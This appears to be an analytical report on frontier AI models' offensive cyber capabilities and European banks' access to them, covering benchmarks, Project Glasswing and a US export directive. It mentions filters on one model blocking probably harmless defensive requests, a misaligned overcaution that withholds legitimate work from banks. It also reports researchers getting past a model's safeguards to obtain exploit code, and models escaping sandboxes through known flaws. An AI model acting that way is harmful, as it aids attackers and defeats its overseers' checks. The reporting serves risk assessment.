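Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make downloadable by the end of that month, did better. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, it completed the same simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. It was much weaker at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, it never took full control of the target, while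 the strongest models did so for about 20. The simulated network also had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so it was much easier to attack than a well-run bank.

By the summer, a model outside the control of American companies could occasionally do something that no model had done before April. That is a short time for a bank's IT department, and Elderson's forecast looks accurate on this point. However, Mythos's ability to write exploits had clearly not become freely available by then.

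It is harder to tell when attackers began to benefit. In late October people started to speak of "Black October", after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the wave as the moment the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. He also thought a great deal of extra patching was happening behind the scenes, and he saw reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and some of the wave may reflect defenders searching harder, as Elderson had asked them to.

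The forecast that more capable models would follow in quick succession was correct. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 less than four weeks after the first interview. By December AISI had built much harder simulated networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of them in every completed run. That network had stronger security controls than the one from April, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the public would not get the same results. Still, if a bank had prepared only for a model as strong as Mythos Preview, its preparations would have been out of date within eight months.

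## The case for access: European banks, US banks and shared findings

Several European authorities thought banks needed Claude Mythos Preview as well as the ECB's advice. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's Bundesbank, told Reuters that the EU should request access. According to StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access To Anthropic's Mythos*, he thought European banks needed the model for the EU to protect itself against attacks that used such models. On 14 May the Bank of Spain also called for wider access and closer international cooperation, as Aguado reported in *Bank of Spain calls for access to advanced AI tools*. In its financial stability report, the bank warned that in adverse scenarios attackers could use the models to strike many targets worldwide at once.

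Euro-area finance ministers demanded access too. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said on 4 May that European Commission officials had met Anthropic and received a technical briefing. According to Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow*, the Commission also wanted a way for European banks and companies to test their defences with the model. The request was fairly modest, because a small trusted team could run such tests without every bank having the model. But The Next Web reported that Spanish officials considered the talks stalled by mid-May.

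### Why access might matter

Frank Elderson advises banks to repair even minor flaws quickly, but no bank has unlimited staff. The best argument for access is that a bank can use Mythos to find which minor flaws an attacker could combine, and repair those first. Without the model, it has to guess or try to repair everything, so it probably gets less security from the same amount of work.

ActuIA's *AI & Banks* made the related complaint that the ECB could demand repair plans and penetration tests but couldn't supply the tool that finds the flaws. Elderson answered that banks had plenty to do in the meantime. That is true, and it is a reason to start work, but it doesn't show how much the model would help.

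The most detailed proposal came from Angeloni (2026), in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, a commentary for Bocconi University in Milan. He wanted ECB Banking Supervision to lead a one-off exercise in which banks would use Mythos on their own systems, to a short deadline and with Anthropic's technical help if possible. The banks would share what they learned rather than use it to gain an advantage over each other. He wanted them to use the model to build better defences as well as to find and close security holes.

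In a joint exercise, few people would need to handle the model, and smaller banks would benefit from work they couldn't afford on their own. However, Angeloni also wanted the results to affect each bank's SREP score. A bank that expects a worse score for every flaw it reveals will probably share less.

Some bankers were calmer. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that Mythos was not causing alarm there and that banks were prepared, according to teiss' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. A chief executive is unlikely to tell journalists that his bank is unprepared, so the remark is weak evidence of how prepared banks were.

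### Who got the model between April and early June

About 50 organisations initially had access through Project Glasswing, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them that Anthropic named. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), a Reuters story, said that Bank of America had also taken part from the start. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) said that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup reportedly had the model too. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters that they knew of no European financial institution with access.

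In late April, one of Reuters' anonymous sources expected European banks to get the model within days, and another within days or weeks, once Anthropic had made sure it could provide the model securely. But the banks were still waiting when the ECB held its meeting on 26 May. Neither Anthropic nor the banks appear to have publicly explained the delay. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Anthropic was resisting wider distribution because that would turn the model itself into a weapon.

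That is a serious argument against access, because each new user adds another way for the model to leak. Angeloni acknowledged this risk even as he argued for using the model. But the risk doesn't fully explain why European banks in particular had to wait. Japan gained access in May, according to Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*, while large British banks were in the same position as those in the euro area.

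Anthropic offered briefings instead of access to the model. The Financial Times reported that it agreed to brief the European Commission and the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries and central banks from the G20 countries. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) described the arrangement with the board as a response to concerns that EU banks would learn nothing about the model. Regulators can learn from a briefing what kinds of attack to expect, but banks still wouldn't know which of their own programs are vulnerable.

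The ECB directly supervises JPMorgan's euro-area subsidiaries, so a few of the roughly 111 significant institutions belonged to groups that had the model. If a parent bank in New York scans a program that the whole group uses and finds a flaw, the subsidiary presumably gets the repair too. The ECB could also ask the subsidiary what the group had learned, though secrecy rules limit what the ECB could then tell other banks.

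It is less clear whether the subsidiaries' own staff could use the model. Harriet Rees, a banking executive who advises the British government on AI, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the few banks with access in Britain were mainly the local operations of US lenders. But an employee's location evidently affected access even at JPMorgan, a Glasswing partner. The bank cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models in June, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use, according to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

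On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the countries included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. Angeloni thought the expansion opened the way for his exercise.

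The extension did less for banks than the list of countries suggests. Anthropic said the new group covered industries that had been poorly represented before, such as power, water, healthcare and communications, but did not mention banking. Many of the new members were software suppliers, whose fixes would reach banks only as patches. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, so those invited on 2 June did not necessarily get access that day.

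### The US directive of 12 June

Three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The company could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

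The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used this power to stop chip shipments to particular customers in China, but never against all foreigners everywhere.

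The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) collected industry reactions, many of them hostile to the order. One security researcher was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that a company should expect a government to believe its product is a munition if the company keeps describing it as one.

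Accounts differ on whether users of the older model, Mythos Preview, were also cut off. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, wrote in July that Glasswing had been "effectively halted". A former White House cyber official described Mythos to Bloomberg as a limited preview that companies had been using, and said the order would cut short their early experiments. Readers could easily take Bloomberg Law's headline about Anthropic shutting down "Mythos access" to mean that Mythos Preview users were cut off too.

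Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and said that "Access to all other Anthropic models will not be affected." Mythos Preview is a different model, so the directive did not end access to it. According to heise, Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had it. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) correctly says that Anthropic withdrew its latest models, but it is wrong if it means that the whole programme stopped.

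The exception is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Heise counted it among the participants that lost access. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* was more precise, reporting that ENISA had been invited to join Glasswing and then learned that it no longer could. Either way, existing American partners kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the main EU body that had been about to join, did not get access. Anthropic may have meant to give ENISA the new model instead, or it may have preferred not to add foreign users while it was in dispute with the government.

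The ban lasted less than three weeks. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

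The episode weakens the simplest version of the case for access. If the Commission had reached a deal with Anthropic in May and euro-area banks had started using the newest model in June, the banks would have lost it on a Friday evening without warning. Any bank that relied on the model for its repair work would have needed another tool immediately.

### What euro-area banks can use now

Reuters still described euro-area banks as "currently excluded from Mythos" in its story on the ECB's July letter, which Euronext carried. On 14 July Anthropic told Seers that it had begun offering Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating further access with the US government. The large British banks still had no date for getting it.

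ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the agency was testing the model but did not have the newer version, Mythos 5.1. The Commission and ENISA were also working on a plan for European access to advanced models, which included a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The plan may eventually give banks tests like those the Commission asked for in the spring.

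No euro-area bank appears to have announced by December 2026 that it has its own access to Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Some may have access without saying so, but there is no good public evidence that the original gap in access has closed for euro-area banks.

Banks can use Fable 5, but it is much less helpful for finding vulnerabilities than its origins suggest. Anthropic's filters block requests that could help either attackers or defenders, and the company gives finding vulnerabilities as an example. The filters also block some requests that are probably harmless. So a bank that asks Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in its payment software will often get its answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

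Anthropic has two other routes that may suit banks better. Claude Security scans a company's code and suggests repairs, using publicly available models such as Opus 4.8. The Cyber Verification Program is meant to let approved organisations use Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. Anthropic said in June it intended to expand that programme. The expansion would matter more to a bank than another general release with strict filters.

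### What US banks found

The best evidence of what European banks were missing comes from their American competitors. Reuters reported in *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) that US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses, citing several unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Quartz (2026), summarising the Reuters reporting, gave a much larger range, from several hundred weaknesses to thousands. The smaller figure probably refers to the weaknesses banks were rushing to fix, and the larger one to everything the model found. Most were of low to moderate severity. Banks were fixing some flaws within days that they might previously have left for weeks, so they had to plan for more service interruptions.

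According to sources quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, the model, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, was expert at linking lower-risk weaknesses into a high-risk one. Banks usually rate the severity of each flaw mostly by itself. A bank using those ratings would leave a forgotten password for later, even if it would let an attacker get from a mortgage form to the payment system.

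Mythos was also good at finding flaws in open-source components and in software the banks had developed themselves. Its findings forced some banks to face decisions about old systems that their makers no longer supported. The banks must have known about those systems already, but the model may have added a demonstration that someone could break into them, which is often more persuasive to a management board than an entry in a list of risks.

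Still, the numbers are hard to interpret. Large banks scan their systems constantly and keep long lists of known minor flaws, so the total means little unless we know how many of these weaknesses older tools had missed. It would also help to know how many were false alarms. The change from weeks to days is easier to understand, but a bank could speed up its repairs without Mythos.

### What US banks could share with Europe

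The ECB asked US banks to share some of this knowledge with euro-area banks. Elderson told the Financial Times it was "unfortunate" that European banks lacked access, and he hoped the US banks at the 26 May meeting would pass on lessons from testing the model.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's terms would have been an obstacle, because partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme (Quartz, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that the company had written confidentiality into partners' agreements at their request. The partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and drawing attention to their involvement.

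In mid-May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, best practices, tools or code at their own discretion, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). The recipients could include other companies, regulators, industry groups and the public. So by the time of the ECB's meeting, Glasswing's terms allowed what Elderson was asking for.

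Responsible disclosure still limited what a bank could say, and Anthropic made it a condition of sharing. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software normally tells its maker first and keeps the details private until a patch exists or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, such deadlines were already running for flaws that Glasswing partners had found. A US bank could not responsibly describe an unpatched flaw to more than 300 people in an online meeting. It might have told a few trusted specialists how to protect a system before a patch existed, but even that carries some risk.

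When a flaw is in a US bank's own program, no outside maker will patch it and other banks don't run the program, so the details would mostly help someone who wanted to attack that bank. A European bank could still learn from the general pattern. If the model kept finding passwords in old server files, for example, it would be worth checking the European bank's old files too.

Methods are the easiest things to share. A US bank can explain how it sorted through thousands of findings, which kinds of system were weakest and how many people it needed for the repairs. It can also pass on the instructions and software it used to direct the model, some of which would probably work with other models. Anthropic offered trusted security teams the tools it had developed for Glasswing partners.

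There is some evidence that US banks shared their findings. Luis de Guindos said that an American bank with access to Mythos gave a presentation at the ECB's meeting. Reuters' sources said that larger US banks were helping to prepare the systems of smaller ones that didn't have the model. There is no public evidence that a US bank gave a euro-area bank the details of a particular flaw, though both would have good reason to keep that quiet.

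The ECB had little power to make US banks share their findings. It can question JPMorgan's subsidiaries, but it doesn't supervise the parent bank, and Anthropic let each partner decide what to share. US banks had a reason to help, since they trade with European banks every day and would suffer if a European bank suddenly couldn't make payments. But they compete with these banks, and experienced security staff busy with urgent repairs have little time to teach others.

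### OpenAI, Mistral and other alternatives

OpenAI was another possible supplier, with a restricted model called GPT-5.5-Cyber that it offered to selected organisations through a programme called Daybreak. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that OpenAI was expanding access in the EU while Anthropic withheld Mythos. The ESRB wrote that neither company had made its restricted model available in the EU at first, and that some member states, but not all, later gained access.

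In the AI Security Institute's tests, the general version of GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview. If those tests are a good guide to reviewing a bank's code, being shut out of Mythos disadvantaged banks much less than the finance ministers feared. People often discussed access as if the choice were between Mythos and nothing.

Mistral, a French AI company, was planning a European model for finding vulnerabilities. The Next Web reported that several European institutions were helping to develop it, including BNP Paribas, the largest bank in the euro area. Mistral and BNP Paribas had signed a three-year commercial agreement in February. As of May, the model had no release date, and nobody had independently shown that it worked.

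Mistral argued in part that banks would be better off with a somewhat weaker European model than with none. But banks already had GPT-5.5, so Mistral's real advantage is that Washington couldn't switch its model off, which looked more valuable after 12 June than in May. The Next Web thought Mistral would struggle without the attack data that Anthropic had gathered. Anthropic's researchers, however, attributed Mythos's hacking skill to general improvements in programming and reasoning. If that is correct, Mistral mainly needs a much stronger general model, which may be even harder to get than the attack data.

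Banks can also download a model and run it on their own computers. Nobody can then withdraw it, and the bank doesn't have to send its source code to an outside company. The strongest downloadable models of the summer were Chinese, and Rees suggested that Britain build relationships with AI companies in China as well as France. Some banks would be reluctant to use a Chinese model. Kimi K3, one of the Chinese models, was much weaker than the best closed models at turning flaws into working attacks, so it may be least helpful in showing which minor flaws are dangerous.

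### What difference would the model make?

For widely used software, the main disadvantage of not having Mythos is that a bank responds to flaws later. Anthropic says Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Every customer can install the patches that follow, but a US bank that finds such a flaw itself may be able to isolate the affected system while it waits for the patch.

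The gap is wider for a bank's own programs and the way it has connected its systems. No outside company will find a dangerous chain of flaws that depends on one bank's passwords and network settings. The model's skill and safeguards both matter here, because if a model finds three minor flaws but its safeguards stop it from showing how they combine, the bank has to do the hardest part itself. A model that can show this is probably the most important thing that Glasswing partners had and euro-area banks did not.

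The value of access remains uncertain. Anthropic's checks after the Amazon report showed that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, but the company described those flaws as minor and relatively simple. The checks are therefore little evidence of whether weaker models could find subtle flaws in a large bank's payment system. Anthropic also had a strong interest in June in showing that Fable 5 was nothing special, whereas in April it had stressed how exceptional Mythos was.

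A direct comparison would be much more informative. A bank could run Mythos 5 and the best tools any bank can buy on the same code and the same copy of its network, with equal budgets. Independent experts would then confirm the findings and count the serious flaws and exploit chains that only Mythos found. US banks with access could do this now, and Angeloni's exercise would have produced such a comparison if it had included other tools. ENISA could run a smaller version on software that European banks share.

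Counting successful attacks would be a poorer test. Serious breaches of large banks are rare, and the US banks that had Mythos also have some of the biggest security budgets in the world. If they suffer fewer breaches than banks in the euro area, Mythos may account for little of the difference.

If Mythos found many dangerous chains that the other tools missed, euro-area banks spent the spring and summer repairing the wrong things first, and the finance ministers were right to press for access. If Mythos and the other tools produced nearly the same lists, the US banks gained mainly by starting repairs within days instead of weeks, which European banks could have done too. US banks' reports make the first possibility plausible, while the British tests of GPT-5.5 point towards the second. The case for access was probably strongest in April, before GPT-5.5 went on sale, and has weakened since.

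## How much the models add to attackers' abilities: the doubts and the tests

Banco de España, the Spanish central bank, asked for access to Claude Mythos Preview in a financial stability report that also contains the best short case against the alarm. It pointed out that the only available information came from Anthropic's own announcements, and that nobody had yet fully and independently validated the model's abilities. Anthropic was competing hard for customers, so its disclosure might partly be market positioning. The central bank saw no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from Mythos or similar models, and it cautioned against alarmist interpretations.

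Calling a product too dangerous to sell brings a company a lot of publicity, and outsiders couldn't check most of Anthropic's claim while it kept the details of unpatched flaws secret. Banco de España added that AI developers were not becoming more open. It cited an index from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, in which leading models met 41% of the transparency requirements on average, 17 percentage points less than in 2024. The OECD's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Uncovers Massive Security Flaws, Triggers Global Cybersecurity Response* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, listed no actual harm as of late May, only harm that could plausibly follow.

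The central bank was sceptical about Mythos in particular and about an emergency in the spring, but it had little doubt about the wider trend. It wrote that even if Mythos turned out to be no better than its competitors, the model would be another step in the steady improvement of tools that criminals can also use, and that several such tools would probably appear and spread. In a table comparing AI with quantum computing, it rated the probability that the AI threat would materialise as high, with a time frame of one to three years.

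When the report appeared in mid-May, one of its premises was already out of date. The British AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had published its test of the model in April, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* covered it the same month. The central bank may have finished its text before then. A single test is also not full validation, but many more results followed.

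### Where the 83% figure came from

The Next Web reported in its story on the ECB's meeting that the model had produced working exploits on its first attempt more than 83% of the time in controlled testing. If that were true, an attacker who knew of six flaws in a bank's systems could expect to break in through about five of them without much effort.

The number almost certainly comes from the system card, a technical document that Anthropic published with the model, where it is a different measure, Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym. This test uses 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model gets a general description of each flaw and has one try at reproducing it by making the program crash. In the payslip server example, an attacker would learn that the server mishandles a certain kind of file and then build a file that crashes it. The bank would lose the server for a while, but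 the attacker would not control it.

Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, themselves note that reproducing a flaw shows that it is real and that an attacker can reach it, but not that the attacker can do any harm with it. They also reported results from ExploitGym, a follow-up test that researchers at Berkeley and other institutions built to measure the harder skill of using a flaw to run one's own code on the target. With a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview did this through the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, or about 17%. Including successes through other flaws, the total was 226.

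The 17% figure also needs adjusting. The testers switched off several standard protections, which made the tasks easier than real attacks. But some of the flaws probably can't be exploited. The test's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can be, which would put the model's success rate on those at roughly a quarter.

The correct figures make Mythos Preview look less dangerous than press reports suggested, but they make the jump from the previous model look bigger. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on CyberGym, so Mythos Preview was only moderately better at reproducing known flaws. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 had 15 successes, about a tenth as many as Mythos Preview.

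### Anthropic's other tests

Anthropic's best-known comparison, 181 working Firefox exploits against two for the earlier Opus 4.6, shows that Mythos Preview was very reliable at exploiting a few flaws, not that it had 181 ways into the browser. According to the system card, researchers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in an older version of Firefox, and ran 250 trials. If the 181 successes came from those trials, as seems likely, the model succeeded 72% of the time. But almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the other models, and it used four different flaws overall, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

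The Firefox test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps malicious code on a web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would also have to get through that. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview escaped such barriers in another browser by combining four flaws, but that was a single case and they gave no success rate.

ExploitBench, which a researcher and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University created, keeps more of the defences in place. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview took full control of V8 through 21 of them. Only one other model took full control, through two flaws, and it needed its own proprietary software. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, had once discussed one of Mythos Preview's solutions with another specialist, but they had dismissed it as too complex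 to attempt.

This is probably the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic ran the test on its own models, but the academics designed it and checked the transcripts afterwards. A program did the scoring, so nobody had to judge whether an exploit was impressive. However, every flaw in the set was already known and the model was given the patch for each one, so the test measures how well the model attacks a browser that hasn't been updated.

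Carlini and colleagues also ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, with no known flaw to start from. It gained full control of ten fully patched targets, while the two earlier models they tested gained full control of none. Although the model's success rate was low, an attacker needs only one such flaw in the right program. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, so cost would not be much of an obstacle to an organised gang.

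The system card also reports that an early version of the model, when tested by outsiders, found no new way to break out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. It did escape by using known flaws and configuration mistakes. This is fairly encouraging for banks that keep their systems patched and properly configured, though one test of an early version is weak evidence.

### What Glasswing's totals can show

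Outsiders can't check most of the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported for Project Glasswing in May, because the partners found them in their own software. Outsiders can learn more from Anthropic's separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of the flaws with these high ratings. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, so the rate of false alarms was low. But they agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported closer agreement in a smaller sample, with experts matching the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of 198 cases.

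Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and wrote that the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities was untrue. He also found the data suspicious because software makers had patched almost none of the flaws. At that point they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said this was because most of the reports were recent and the volunteers who maintain open-source software were overloaded. That is plausible, and a flaw can be real even if it is repaired slowly. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details is harder to answer.

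The complaints returned in the autumn. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, used Anthropic's public record of its findings in open-source software, which had grown to 37,966. Only 217 were marked as fixed, while 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. VulnCheck asked how Anthropic could report that 94.2% of its findings were real, given the duplicates and withdrawals.

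The public record on Glasswing covers only open-source software, so it doesn't include anything that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, therefore went too far in presenting the 217 repairs as the result of the whole programme. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's own figures and found the criticism only partly justified.

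Later in November Anthropic reported that it had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Its categories evidently differ from VulnCheck's, so the two sets of totals don't show that the number of repairs tripled within a month.

None of these totals measures what an attacker could do. VulnCheck came closest by checking how many of the flaws criminals had used. It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks that used two of them. Anthropic told the software makers before anyone else to prevent such attacks. That may explain the low number, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. A criminal with the same model would keep the flaws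 secret and choose the most useful ones.

### The British tests

AISI had no product to sell, and it designed its own tests. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. (The slightly lower figure in AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5 presumably comes from a somewhat different set of tasks.)

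These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company needs many steps in the right order. AISI tests this with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to the ESRB, models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the simulation on average, which is about 11 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

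AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May, this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3. The new version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The ESRB wrote that the latest models could complete every step, which was true of their best attempts but not yet of a typical one. It was nearly true of a typical attempt by the summer, when, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came close to finishing "The Last Ones".

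AISI also estimated how quickly the models were improving. It worked out how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, and then the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

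It is unclear by how much they beat them, because the tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI had set a fairly low limit on how much text the model could process per task. Only those six would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed people on only a few of them. The doubling time is therefore a rough estimate, though METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, found a similar pace for ordinary programming.

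For a bank, the main weakness of these tests is that nobody was defending the simulated networks. A large bank has staff and software watching for intruders, and an attacker who sets off alarms may be locked out within minutes. In AISI's simulations, the models could set off alarms without being locked out. The models also started inside the network, so they didn't have to get past the outer defences. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

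The limit on the length of each attempt also made the models look weaker than they were. AISI capped attempts at "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write, and the results were still improving at that limit. An attacker could use more tokens. According to The Decoder, an attempt of that length cost AISI only $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Such an attempt may fail, but an attacker can afford many of them at that price.

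By December, there was also less doubt that the models could break into well-defended networks. Two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, which had stronger controls and no way in planted by its designers, though this did not show that they could break into a real bank.

### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI collected all the public evidence to assess whether the concern about Mythos was justified. It combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, so Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill.

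The review also explains why many people had thought GPT-5.5 was just as good. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and not the stronger version that Glasswing partners received in April. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. GPT-5.5 is therefore a less complete substitute for Mythos than AISI's first comparison suggested, at least for showing which flaws are dangerous. The size of the gap remains uncertain because the two intervals overlap, and with only ten attempts each, 6 successes against 3 could easily be luck.

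Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. The best models had already mastered every good test of this skill, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 large organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview.

But the organisations had also begun to search much harder. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own programme. A company that starts paying for thousands of hours of searching will find more flaws even with last year's model. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That partly supports the sceptics, though recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

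Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a more telling example. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. In November VulnCheck reported that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. So there was little left for the new model to find where people had already searched thoroughly with older ones, but much of the software in a bank has probably never had such a search.

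Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had better results. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of the browser. This comparison has the same problem as the others, because Mozilla may have searched longer the second time. Mozilla considered the model as good as an elite security researcher but reported no entirely new kinds of flaw.

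Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains why such comparisons will always be doubtful. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, points out that discoveries in real software depend on which system the searchers choose, when they look, what tools they use and how lucky they are. Once they disclose a flaw, nobody can fairly test another model on it. Tests with known answers are repeatable, but they cover only the attack routes that someone has planted or documented. Irregular's solution is to put real software into a controlled setting, so that every model faces the same conditions.

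Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. This saves experts a lot of time, which would help a criminal gang with few experts at least as much as a bank.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The tests measure what models can do, not how criminals use them. Real attacks provided little evidence of that use until the autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security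 practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

The attackers had apparently not needed a model as good as Mythos Preview. They did familiar things more often and at lower cost, much as the ESRB had expected in July when it wrote that the new models would lower the "price of admission" for attackers. A bank that had spent the summer looking only for new kinds of flaws would have prepared for the wrong attack. However, the agency can describe only the attacks it knows about, and a novel attack is more likely to go unnoticed.

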